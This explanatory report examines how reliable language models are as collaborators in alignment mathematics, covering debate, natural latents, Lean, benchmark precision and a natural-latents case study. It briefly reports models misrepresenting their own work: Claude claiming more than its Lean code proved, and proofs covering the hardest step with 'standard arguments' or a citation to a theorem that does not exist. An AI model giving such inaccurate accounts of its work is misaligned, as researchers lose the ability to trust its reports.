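# How reliable are language models as collaborators in deriving mathematical results for alignment research?

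## What mathematics does alignment research need, and what do language models do in it?

Alignment theory uses mathematics to study whether and how people can make AI systems do what they intend. Most alignment research is experimental: researchers train a system, test how it behaves and adjust the training. Theory matters most where testing is not enough, because a system can behave well in every test and badly afterwards, or because its output is too complex for anyone to judge. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what mathematics might supply in such cases: indicators that predict failure, proofs that some goal is impossible, and new algorithms. Researchers now do part of this mathematics with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. How much they should trust the results depends a good deal on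 which part of the work the model did.

### What the theorems are about

Alignment research has no single framework. In debate, one method of supervising AI, two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judges the argument. Theorems about debate concern which rules let a judge with little time reach the right verdict on questions far too big to work through directly.

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet proved or disproved. The alignment researcher Abram Demski uses it in *what comes with cheap math* (2026) to model both human intellectual progress and AI systems that improve over time, and asks when the humans can justifiably trust the AI.

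Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics that studies models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. It relates what such a model learns to the geometry of those settings. AISI is interested in the theory because one of its quantities, the local learning coefficient, might show when a network is passing from one phase of training to another, perhaps early enough for someone to intervene.

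A natural latent is a variable that explains the dependence between several observed variables and that an observer can recover from any one of them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the temperature of a gas at equilibrium as an example. An observer can work out the temperature from either of two chunks of the gas some distance apart, and once they know it, the details of one chunk give no further information about the other. The bias of a loaded die meets only the first condition, because it explains why the rolls resemble each other but no single roll reveals it. Natural latents are relevant to alignment because they bear on translation between two minds' concepts. The minds can predict the same observations with quite different internal concepts, and Wentworth and Lorell proved conditions under which one mind's concept is guaranteed to be a function of the other's.

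### From an intuition to a claim about AI

A result in this field usually starts as an intuition, which researchers turn into a definition, then a precise statement, then a proof. Finally, they interpret what the theorem implies about AI. In practice they move back and forth between these steps, but the order is useful for finding where something went wrong.

The intuition behind debate is that a false answer must rest on some smaller falsehood, so an honest opponent can keep challenging the false part until what remains is simple enough for a human to judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) formalises this by representing human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to any question, and the debaters and judge as algorithms that may consult it.

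They also need a definition of a fair argument, which is less obvious. Suppose Alice defends a claim that holds if most published papers on a topic support it. If she says two thirds of them do when at most half do, she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Her opponent Bob then has at least a one in four chance of finding a misreported paper by picking one at random from her two thirds. But if she says 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single misreported paper is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. So Li and colleagues define a measure of how sensitive a breakdown is to mistakes in its parts, and they let Bob win outright by showing that Alice's breakdown is too sensitive. In the first case the measure is 4, the inverse of Bob's one in four chance.

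This lets them state a theorem. Alice can always win by honest play if the claim is true, and Bob can win with overwhelming probability if it is false. The number of repetitions Bob needs grows roughly as ρ^d, where ρ is the limit on sensitivity and d is the number of rounds. Searching through every sub-claim, with q of them per round, would mean checking q^d of them.

The last step is to interpret what a theorem implies for real systems. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest using debate to train a coding system, with one debater writing the code and the other reviewing it. Whether the system would then be honest depends on how well the oracles and algorithms in the proof represent people and neural networks. An earlier result on debate fell short on this point. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proved that watching a suitably structured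 debate lets a human with limited computing power judge solutions to far more complex problems than they could alone. The theorem is correct, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In 2020 Barnes pointed out that when the debaters have equal and limited power, one can make a false argument that the other has no efficient way to refute.

A toy example makes it easier to see how each step can fail by itself. The intuition is that several reviewers catch more errors than one. The definition is that a reviewer is a process that misses any given error with probability at most p. The statement to prove is that if n reviewers work independently, the probability that all of them miss a given error is at most p^n. The proof is to multiply the n probabilities. The interpretation is that five copies of a language model, each of which misses one error in ten, together miss one in 100,000.

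- The intuition may miss the danger. If an AI system does harm by carrying out a careless request to the letter, its output contains no error for a reviewer to find, and the rest of the chain can be faultless.
- The definition lets in a reviewer that rejects everything. It never misses an error, so it qualifies with p = 0, and the theorem is true of it and useless.
- The statement can drift. Someone writes that reviewers miss one error in ten "on average", where the definition said "any given error". Suppose no reviewer can see a tenth of the errors and every reviewer sees the rest. The average miss rate is one in ten, and a panel of five, or of fifty, does no better. The multiplication is still valid, but for a statement nobody wrote down.
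- A proof can be wrong though its theorem is true. Suppose the argument uses only the fact that each pair of reviewers is independent. Three reviewers who each miss half of all errors can be independent in pairs and still all miss together one time in four, where full independence gives one in eight.
- Five copies of one model share their training, and probably their blind spots. The mathematics is correct and the figure of one in 100,000 is fiction.

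### Informal proofs, proof assistants and Lean

An informal proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose for readers to check. It skips whatever the writer expects a competent reader to fill in, so checking is slow and its quality depends on the reader. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Formalization means translating definitions, statements and proofs into that language.

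Most work that combines language models with a proof assistant uses Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013. Older proof assistants such as Coq, Isabelle and Mizar have each attracted fewer mathematicians, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Part of Lean's appeal is Mathlib, a large shared library that lets everyone build on lemmas others have formalized. A person or a model writes a statement and then a proof that draws on the library. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small core called the kernel checks them and accepts or rejects the proof. The kernel can itself have bugs, so Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) recommends exporting the proof and running it through several other checkers, in the hope that they do not share the same bug.

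In the reviewer example, Lean would reject the argument from pairs and any attempted proof of the false "on average" version. But it would accept the theorem with the reject-everything reviewer included. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is interesting. As the mathematician Alex Kontorovich told the Simons Foundation, it will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

### The jobs a model can take

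A language model can work on almost any stage of deriving a result. How hard it is to check the output matters most to the researcher, and this varies enormously from task to task.

- Suggesting definitions. A researcher describes a worry and the model proposes a formal version of it. No program can test whether the definition captures the worry. Someone has to try it on cases, and has to think of the right cases. This is the most expensive output to check, and every later step depends on it.
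- Conjecturing. Small cases can often refute a conjecture cheaply, though they cannot establish it. Anthropic (2026) described an example from physics. Researchers had worked out by hand some formulas for the scattering of small numbers of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the formulas, spotted a pattern and conjectured one formula for any number of gluons. Another setup of the same model then derived the formula independently and proved it in about 12 hours. It also agreed with relations that physicists already knew.
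- Proving. An informal proof costs an expert's hours, or weeks if it is long. A Lean proof costs computer time, plus the trouble of reading what it claims to prove.
- Seeking counterexamples. These are often the cheapest of all to check. The two kinds of error that sink the "on average" statement above take a line to describe and a minute to verify. A counterexample built from infinite objects may need a proof of its own.
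- Checking. If a model reports a gap at a certain line, a person can look at that line. If it reports that a proof is fine, the person has only the model's word, so the two verdicts are worth quite different amounts.
- Formalizing. The kernel takes care of the proof. A person still has to decide whether the formal statement is faithful, meaning that it says what the informal claim was supposed to say. Demski had Claude verify its results in Lean, and several times found big gaps between what Claude claimed and what the Lean code proved.

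One model can do several of these jobs in a row. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a paper on its new result about the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory, and recommended that a human number theorist validate the result. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the argument, while Claude and a third employee formalized it and ran the formal proof through Comparator, a tool that checks an untrusted Lean proof against a trusted copy of the statement. A theorist working alone on a new definition, with a deadline, will rarely have this much checking.

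### How opinion changed, 2025 to 2026

In early 2025 researchers still disagreed about whether models had contributed anything at all. Cole Wyeth wrote that they had "never done anything important", and that they had proved no theorem anyone cared about and found no novel connection in any science. In February Demski asked readers whether anyone could name an insight from a model that had helped a scientific or mathematical project and was not available anywhere else. Demski thought it "plausible (but not certain)" that someone could, partly because of a second-hand story about a chemist whose stalled synthesis a model had fixed.

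The replies offered little evidence. One reader cited FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model wrote millions of programs, a few of which generated a combinatorial object of some interest to mathematicians. Another objected that the model had been only one part of a larger search. Someone brought up a paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez, who had used models that suggested a conjecture and found a neater proof than their own. But the three had proved the conjecture first, and had picked the neater proof out of many wrong ones. The general standard was "conceptual knowledge production", and Wyeth said that a proof of any open conjecture would count, as long as nobody had constructed the conjecture for the purpose.

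Models have since passed that test many times on open conjectures. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how mathematicians' shock had given way to something like wonder by the start of 2026. Early that year, a 23-year-old used ChatGPT and Lean to solve a problem of Paul Erdős's that had been open for 60 years, with a little over 80 minutes of computing. In March, Willison (2026) quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had just learned that Claude had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. Knuth supposed he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI.

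Over the summer OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade, and said each solution cost less than $2,000. Willison noted that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without solving. Without that number, readers can't work out how often a model's attempt succeeds, though the omission doesn't diminish the ten solutions.

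On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper in English, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof.

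Wyeth's broader standard is harder to apply, but alignment theorists have more reason to care about it because they usually have to work out what statement to prove first. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, has had an agreed statement since the nineteenth century, and experts had vetted the version in Mathlib before the proof arrived. When Demski returned to the subject in 2026, now working with Claude on trust between logical inductors, he had plenty of candidate theorems. He was spending his weeks going through them slowly to judge whether the mathematics was a decent model of anything real.

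## How often are derivations by language models right?

The best evidence on how often models' proofs are right comes from research mathematics, where people have put hundreds of problems to models and asked experts to grade the answers. The solve rate is the share of problems that a model solves, and is easy to confuse with precision, the share of its claimed solutions that are right. A model that tries 100 problems, offers 20 proofs and gets 10 of them right has a solve rate of 10% and a precision of 50%. Someone deciding whether to believe a particular proof needs the precision, but announcements of successes often leave out the numbers required to calculate it.

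### Correct answers to the wrong question

In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on the company's Gemini model, on 700 Erdős problems that Thomas Bloom's online database listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that 212 answers passed Aletheia's own check of its proofs in ordinary language. Mathematicians graded these answers and found 12 ambiguous, 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

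Among answers that passed the system's own check, 31.5% were logically correct and 6.5% correctly answered the intended question. The grades are a little rough because most of the first-round graders were not specialists in the relevant areas and were trying to narrow down the answers quickly.

The other 50 technically correct answers were mathematically meaningless. Nobody had given Aletheia the conventions listed on Bloom's site, and it often interpreted a technical term in a legitimate sense that the problem didn't intend. "Convolution", for example, can be additive or Dirichlet. Other problem statements on the website were missing a condition that Erdős's papers had included. The website had copied Problem 75 accurately, but Erdős's own formulation was flawed. The flawed version wasn't trivial, and Aletheia had solved it correctly before outside experts told the team about the flaw.

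Aletheia answered two versions of Problem 654 and got one right. The problem is whether, among n points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must have almost n different distances to the others. Aletheia put half the points on the vertical axis, at plus or minus powers of 3, and half on the horizontal axis, at plus or minus powers of 2. A circle through four of them would have to cross each axis twice, and by elementary geometry a power of 3 would then equal a power of 2, which is impossible. Each point is equally far from both members of every mirror-image pair on the other axis, so it has fewer than 3n/4 different distances. The answer to the question as the database stated it is therefore no. Elsewhere Erdős had added the condition that no three points lie on a line, which this example breaks. Aletheia mentioned that condition, but its answer for that case was wrong.

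The team spent longer searching for existing solutions than checking the proofs. At one point they believed they had nine new solutions, but after more searching they had five. The other eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, of which Aletheia had located five itself and rediscovered three. The answer to problem 1089 was in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors apparently didn't realise they had resolved one of Erdős's questions. The team thought that none of the five new solutions would make a research paper by itself, and that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure.

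Misread problems are probably overrepresented among solved ones, because a statement that has lost a condition is often easier to settle. *OEIS Open* (2026) makes this point about conjectures mistranslated into a formal language. It also cites a project with a much better record, which began with 2,649 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, used Gemini to choose 500 that looked suitable for automatic proof, and resolved 44. A human reviewed all 44 and found no mistranslation. This may be mostly because conjectures about integer sequences are concrete and leave less room for interpretation than many of Erdős's questions.

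### What expert referees found

First Proof is a series of tests in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that they have solved but not published, so a model can't find the answer online. The first ten appeared in February 2026. Most were lemmas from larger works, and the organisers thought ten too few for a benchmark (*First Proof*, 2026). Anyone could enter and nobody graded the answers formally. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reported that some of the solutions were nearly impossible to vet.

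Google entered two versions of Aletheia. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that the two versions together solved six of the ten problems, according to the majority opinion of experts they had consulted themselves. Both versions attempted the same six problems and returned nothing for the other four. At least one version solved each of the six, but only nine of the twelve answers were correct. In one of the three incorrect answers, Aletheia interpreted a technical term in an outdated sense. In another, it applied a rule about Euler characteristics, numbers that describe the shape of a space, without the finiteness condition that the rule needs. Choosing the better of two answers also takes expertise, which Google's team supplied itself. For some problems, OpenAI also used human judgement to choose the best of a few attempts, according to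 its *First Proof submissions*.

One of the nine correct answers is disputed. Five of seven experts accepted the proof, and two thought it was incomplete. None of the experts pointed to an error. They disagreed about how much detail a step needed for the proof to be publishable, so there isn't really a definite answer to whether it passed.

The organisers ran the second round themselves, using models available at the end of May 2026, with no human help during the test. Thirty experts graded the anonymised answers, with two or three experts assessing each one. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the editorial decision on each of the 39 answers. Seventeen passed, three needed major revisions and 19 were rejected. A pass means the mathematics was right or needed only small corrections.

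ProofCouncil, an academic program that coordinates several models, passed on six of the nine problems for which it produced an answer. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with one prompt per problem, passed on five of ten, as did a system from the University of California, Los Angeles. Princeton's system passed on one of ten, though technical faults had spoiled some of its runs. Excluding Princeton's, 16 of 29 answers passed. Across all four systems, 22 answers failed, and at least five of those contained an admission that they were incomplete. If a reader had discarded the answers with such admissions, about half of the rest would have been right.

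In the failed proofs, referees repeatedly found that the routine parts were meticulous but the hardest step was covered only by a phrase such as "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that didn't contain the result. On a problem contributed by Larry Guth, ChatGPT deduced the statement it had to prove from an essentially identical theorem, which it attributed to an earlier paper of Guth's. The paper has no such theorem. On another problem, it cited a result as holding everywhere when the result holds only almost everywhere (outside a set of measure zero). The editors thought a non-expert would have trouble spotting this. OpenAI may have made matters worse by instructing the model in its prompt not to return until it had a complete proof.

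All four systems solved the seventh problem, which asked whether a certain geometric object can always be shrunk to a point. A counterexample proves that the answer is no. The human authors had spent two or three hours trying to prove a related positive claim before they looked for a counterexample and found one immediately.

In the third round, in October 2026, the organisers tested five systems on ten new problems. Wrong answers could score below zero, so that a system would do better to decline a problem than to answer it wrongly. ProofCouncil gave passing answers to nine problems, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's successor to the model of the previous round, to seven. According to First Proof (2026), the ProofCouncil run cost $1,888 and the Astra run $36. MerLean, an academic system, gave four passing answers. Siege, Anthropic's entry, gave three. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure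 for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) records that Siege declined five of the problems, so three of the five answers it gave passed. An entry built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 submitted no answer free of major errors. Citation was still weak, with adequate references in only four of Astra's ten answers.

### Successes that somebody chose to publish

In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had found solutions in existing papers that Bloom hadn't known about when he listed the problems as open. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" and Weil deleted it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A few months later GPT-5.2 Pro and a system called Aristotle produced a proof for problem 397, but the problem turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical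 Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

Those claims proved smaller when someone examined them closely. Even real successes don't establish a success rate unless the number of attempts is known. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents the August 2026 results as a selection, all from an internal version of Astra, and Bloom rated them as "big news". But OpenAI did not report the number of attempts, and a company that can choose which problems to include after seeing the answers can publish a list with no failures, whatever the solve rate was.

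Public registers also lack a count of attempts. A volunteer wiki of AI work on Erdős problems listed 57 problems under solutions by AI alone by the end of June 2026. But *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the wiki doesn't record how many problems people tried, and that it mixes full solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones.

OpenAI's October 2026 release was more informative because the company said how many problems it had tried. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to a model and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. It described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, so full solutions made up roughly 6% of the problems tried. An earlier announcement had suggested 45%. The prompts were public for only ten of the proofs.

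The release contained hundreds of preprints. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs, and Leech and colleagues counted 14 others that had needed repairs, which they considered normal at the frontier of mathematics. These 17 faulty proofs are a minimum, counted only four days after the release, though so few would be an excellent record if no more were found. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, which makes a mistake in the reasoning very unlikely, although nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For the rest, the number of known errors depends on how many people have read the proofs. The release also contains no information about the other 3,600 or so problems. The model may have said it was stuck, or it may have produced thousands of wrong proofs that OpenAI threw away, and the difference matters to a theorist who asks a model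 for a single proof.

### Why there is no single error rate

| Test | Models from | Kind of rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems, Feng and colleagues | December 2025 | Precision | 63 of 200 answers correct, 13 on the intended question |
| First Proof round one, Feng and colleagues | Early 2026 | Precision | 9 of 12 answers correct, one of them disputed |
| First Proof round two, Abouzaid and colleagues | May 2026 | Precision | 17 of 39 answers passed |
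| First Proof round three, First Proof | October 2026 | Precision | Astra 7 of 10, ProofCouncil 9 of 10 |
| OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues | October 2026 | Solve rate | Results on 372 of about 4,000 problems |

Averaging these results would be a mistake, partly because people chose the problems with opposite aims. Before the second round of First Proof, the contributors tried their problems on several of that spring's models, for up to 30 minutes each, and none of the models solved any of the ten that went into the test. Nobody filters a theorist's everyday lemmas this way, so models probably do better on those. On the other hand, mathematicians had already solved every First Proof problem in at most eight pages, or twelve in the third round. An open problem may have no proof that short, and a new conjecture may be false.

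The models also changed within months. OpenAI's model went from five passes out of ten in June to seven in October, for less than a third of the cost. Some of that gain is surely progress, but the problems and the scoring changed too, and *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two rounds. With only ten problems, even a random sample with seven passes would be consistent with a true pass rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

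Going by the counts, the best systems of late 2026 are right more often than not when proving a clearly stated lemma with a proof of moderate length, but they are wrong often enough that someone has to check. They usually fail on problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, and there is no good public figure for how often a claimed solution is wrong. The figures from December 2025 now overstate how often models make errors in logic. They may be less out of date about misread questions, because a model that is better at proving things will also be better at proving the wrong thing, unless it has improved as much at noticing what people meant.

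### One mathematician, a year apart

Benchmarks can't show how useful a model is for someone's own research questions. Aaron Pixton, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, has written about his experience twice. In August 2025, after three years of experiments, he reported in *Large Language Models in Math* (Pixton, 2025) that models were helpful for writing code, searching the literature and typesetting, but not for proofs. A human proof usually has a few visible places where it might go wrong, but he thought any line of a model's proof might be wrong. One model split a problem into odd and even n, then stated in passing in the even case that n/2 is odd, which is false when n is a multiple of 4. Pixton had also seen mathematicians post model proofs that impressed them and later turned out to be bogus, and he suspected that most people are worse at checking such proofs than they think.

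A year later, in a second document with the same title, Pixton (2026) reports that he was using models fairly often, though he doubted they sped up his research by more than about 15%. They had improved most as a check on his own thinking. He would write out a statement he was unsure of and ask whether he had missed something simple. He could recognize a counterexample or a standard proof at a glance, but a long argument needed checking, and often he didn't bother.

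Once he did bother, after he suggested an approach to a statement he cared about and the model produced a four-step proof. The first step contained a small observation that was new to him, but the other three each relied on a very believable lemma whose justification was sketchy or wrong. He spent a few days trying to understand the lemmas and get the model to fix them, then gave up and found a better argument himself. In hindsight, he would have taken the observation and stopped reading.

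Pixton's opinion changed less than the benchmark results did. He says his experience is idiosyncratic, and in August 2026 he probably didn't have a model as strong as the one behind OpenAI's ten results. That may explain some of the gap, but the kind of question seems to matter more. First Proof consists of self-contained problems with definite answers. Many of Pixton's questions were requests for a good formula or a nice description of some object, and models had more trouble with these. Many others were side questions he had come across while thinking about something else, and he thought they were probably the wrong ones to ask.

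### What carries over to alignment theory

Alignment theorists work more like Pixton than like the contestants in First Proof, because they are often still deciding what to prove. This makes the 50 valid but meaningless answers in the Erdős study the most worrying result in the evidence. Those problems came from a settled field and had been on a public website whose maintainer corrected mistakes, while a definition that a theorist drafted last week has had far fewer readers. Theorists can at least say what they meant if they notice that the model has proved something else, whereas Google's team had to infer the intentions of Erdős, who died in 1996.

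Mathematics also has more experts available to check results than alignment theory, which is a much smaller field. First Proof found three specialists for each problem, and Google needed seven opinions on a single disputed answer. When OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a group that included Noga Alon and Timothy Gowers posted a shortened, human-verified version of the proof the same day. By contrast, people disagreed publicly about whether one construction in the August results was correct, and some accepted language models' answers about which side was right, according to *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026). For a new result about logical inductors or natural latents, the people best able to judge it may be the ones who asked the model for it.

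Alignment's thinner literature could raise or lower precision. Abouzaid and colleagues found that systems did best when a problem resembled published results. Three systems solved one problem by adapting a proof its contributor had published to a slightly different setting. Alignment research has fewer published proofs about its own concepts for a model to adapt. But much of its mathematics is ordinary probability and information theory, where such proofs are plentiful, and many of its lemmas are probably easier than the problems in First Proof.

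Lack of novelty matters less in alignment research than in pure mathematics. Eight of the 13 good answers in the Erdős study duplicated known work, which is a problem for a company that wants to announce discoveries. But a theorist who needs a lemma can usually use one that has already been proved, as long as the model gives the right reference and the lemma's conditions hold in the theorist's problem.

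There are no success rates to carry over for the earliest steps of the work, finding good conjectures and definitions. First Proof's organisers consider these steps at least as important as proving things, but in June 2026 they had no concrete proposal for testing whether AI systems can do them. A theorist who asks a model to prove a lemma can start from a rough figure such as seven in ten and adjust it, but has no comparable figure when asking for a definition of deception or trust.

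## What happened when models worked on the natural latents theorem?

From April 2025 well into 2026, a handful of alignment researchers tried to prove one conjecture about natural latents. They worked mostly in public, so we can see what models did at each stage, including in failed attempts. John Wentworth and David Lorell published a proof in August 2025 but had to withdraw the claim two months later. In August 2026, Lorell published another proof, which language models had helped him find. Lean accepted it, but he gave no prose version.

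### The conjecture

Take two observed variables, X and Y, and a third variable V that somebody proposes as the explanation of why they are related. Two quantities, both in bits, measure how good the explanation is. The conditional entropy H(A|B) is how uncertain someone remains about A after learning B. The conditional mutual information I(A;B|C) is how much A tells someone about B when they already know C. V then has three errors:

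- I(X;Y|V), the mediation error, is the dependence between X and Y that V leaves unexplained.
- I(V;X|Y) is what X reveals about V to someone who already knows Y.
- I(V;Y|X) is what Y reveals about V to someone who already knows X.

The last two are redundancy errors. If all three errors are small, V is an approximate stochastic natural latent. This definition lets V contain noise. For example, attaching an independent coin flip to V changes none of the errors, because X and Y carry no information about the coin, but neither X nor Y then determines all of V.

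A deterministic natural latent, Γ, can't contain such noise. Its errors, I(X;Y|Γ), H(Γ|X) and H(Γ|Y), must all be small, so X alone must nearly determine Γ, and so must Y alone. Attaching a coin flip to Γ would add a full bit to both H(Γ|X) and H(Γ|Y).

The conjecture is that there is a constant C such that, for any X and Y with finitely many values, some deterministic Γ satisfies

I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C × [ I(X;Y|V) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X) ]

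whatever V is. One value of C has to work for every distribution.

This is easy to prove when V's errors are exactly zero. The values of X and Y then fall into blocks, with X and Y always in the same block and independent of each other inside it. The block's label is a natural latent, and either variable determines it.

When small errors are allowed, the blocks are no longer sharply separated. Suppose there are 32 coins with evenly spaced biases, labelled from 00000 to 11111. Someone picks one and tosses it in two batches of 200, and X and Y are the numbers of heads in each batch. The full label explains all the dependence between the batches, but neither batch is enough to determine its last digits. The first digit, which roughly corresponds to whether the coin favours heads, is easy to recover from either batch but leaves a lot of the dependence unexplained. Each further digit explains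 more and is harder to recover. If the conjecture is true, there is always a tolerable compromise between explaining the dependence and being recoverable from either batch, though it need not come from cutting off digits.

Wentworth and Lorell cared about the conjecture because their theorem on translating between two minds' concepts works best with deterministic latents. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* proves that such latents are approximately unique, as concepts that different minds are supposed to share should be. An earlier version of their paper used stochastic latents, and they thought it was mediocre, with an "ugly and confusing caveat on everything". But stochastic latents are more general and easier to find in data. A proof of the conjecture would let them assume deterministic latents without losing much generality.

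In April 2025, $500 was offered for a proof, with a factor of 2 or 3 between the deterministic and stochastic latents' errors considered acceptable. Models contributed little at this stage. One respondent had a plan for a proof, but Gemini couldn't complete it. Another used OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4 to calculate the errors in a difficult-looking example, where every deterministic latent on a short list had a largest error more than five times the stochastic latent's. The write-up also contained a false claim about independence, which the respondent said was their own mistake and not a model's. The models' arithmetic was right, but another reader tried a latent that wasn't on the list, the variable that is 1 when both observables are 1, and the factor fell to about two and a half.

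### The proof of August 2025

Nobody claimed the bounty, and in August Wentworth and Lorell announced that they had solved the problem themselves. Their proof began by resampling V, which means replacing it with a new value drawn from its probability distribution given Y. Once Y is known, X gives no further information about the new V, so one of the redundancy errors is exactly zero. Resampling could make the other errors much larger, but Wentworth and Lorell thought they had ruled this out with a lemma, which they published as *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025).

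The next day they published the full argument, with a constant of 9, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), where ∃ stands for "there exists". They took one of the resampled latents that was optimal, meaning that reducing any of its errors would increase another. They showed that some values of such a latent make identical predictions, so merging them doesn't increase the errors. After enough merging, the latent is deterministic.

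A reader of that post offered an example. The temperature of a bathroom predicts whether the mirror fogs up and whether someone in the room has goose pimples, but neither observation reveals the exact temperature. Merging would leave a variable with two values, one for temperatures at which the mirror fogs and one for all others. This only works if goose pimples depend on roughly the same temperature range, as noted in a follow-up comment.

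Readers were enthusiastic about the post. One had worried that the research programme was stuck, and took the result as evidence that it could still make real progress. Wentworth and Lorell expected to use the result as the foundation for almost all their later work on natural latents, and within two weeks they had rewritten their paper around deterministic latents. But Jeremy Gillen commented under the lemma that its first part "feels like magic", which made him suspicious.

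Gillen and Alfred Harwood then worked through the proof, hoping to improve the constant. They took about 20 hours to find a fatal flaw and several more days to understand and confirm it (Gillen and Harwood, 2026, *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*).

The flaw was in the lemma. Each of V's errors is a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution, P, is from another, Q. The proof replaced this with a simpler quadratic formula that is accurate when P and Q are close, then scaled down the probabilities of most outcomes until the differences between P and Q were tiny. But the formula is only accurate when the ratio of Q to P is close to 1, and scaling doesn't change that ratio. If P gives an outcome probability z and Q gives it 4z, the ratio stays at 4 however small z becomes.

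They also had a numerical counterexample, in which resampling multiplied an error by more than 10. One of them had been so sure it was a rounding error that he spent a full day looking for the bug in his code. Wentworth and Lorell had also dismissed similar counterexamples as rounding errors. That was reasonable, because the examples put almost all the probability on one outcome and some of the later ones involved probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹. Gillen and Harwood ruled out rounding error by switching to a program that calculates to any desired precision, then switching again when that program turned out to have a bug. With Lorell's help, they strengthened the examples until the factor had no limit.

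Wentworth and Lorell first replied that the flaw might not be fatal, because another term in the formula also went to zero. After looking at the code, they put the chance that it was fatal to a large part of their theory at more than 80%. The paper's translation theorems still held, since they assume a deterministic latent. But the argument that this assumption is only slightly restrictive no longer held, and Wentworth and Lorell added a note that the problem was still open.

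### A correct lemma that didn't rescue the proof

The conjecture could still be true, and within days they were looking for a new way to prove it. They wondered whether the errors from imposing several conditions on a distribution, one after another, would add up. Lorell refuted the most general version of this idea numerically. They then proved it for the redundancy conditions after an evening of back and forth with a language model.

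The lemma compares P, the true distribution of X, Y and V, with three altered distributions that keep P's joint distribution of X and Y. In Q, V depends only on X, through P(V|X). In S, V depends only on Y, through P(V|Y). R is the result of imposing both conditions in turn, first the one with X and then the one with Y. The lemma is that D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S), where D(P‖Q) is the KL divergence of Q from P. The proof has three steps.

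1. D(S‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q). For a given Y, the probabilities of V under S are an average of P(V|X,Y) over the possible values of X. Under R they are an average of P(V|X), with the same weights. By a standard result, the log-sum inequality, averaging two families of distributions in the same way cannot move them further apart.
2. D(P‖R) = D(P‖S) + D(S‖R). Both S and R predict V from Y alone, and S does it with the true probabilities. The extra cost of predicting with R is therefore exactly the divergence between S and R.
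3. Replace D(S‖R) in the second step with the larger quantity D(P‖Q) from the first.

The argument is correct, and someone who knows information theory can check it in a few minutes. This was a good use of a model because the researchers knew what they wanted to prove and the answer was short. One of them said it slightly raised his estimate of how useful models were for his work.

They hoped the lemma would be an important step towards repairing the theorem, but it bounds a slightly different quantity from the one they needed. Resampling V from X gives the distribution Q, so the remaining redundancy error is D(Q‖R), but the lemma bounds D(P‖R). There is no general way to get from one to the other, because the two directions of KL divergence can differ enormously. For example, if P gives an event probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and Q gives it 1%, then D(P‖Q) is about 0.015 bits and D(Q‖P) is about 0.92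 bits. An outcome that is almost impossible under P hardly counts in an average over P, and resampling can make it much more common.

In his next attempt, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025), Lorell replaced KL divergence with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with the midpoint between them and averages the results. Its square root is a true distance, so the distance from Q to R is at most the sum of the distances from Q to P, P to S and S to R. If the original redundancy errors are ε₁ and ε₂, those three distances are at most √ε₁, √ε₂ and √ε₁, so the new redundancy error is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)². A similar argument limits the new mediation error. If all the original errors are equal, each new error is at most nine times as large.

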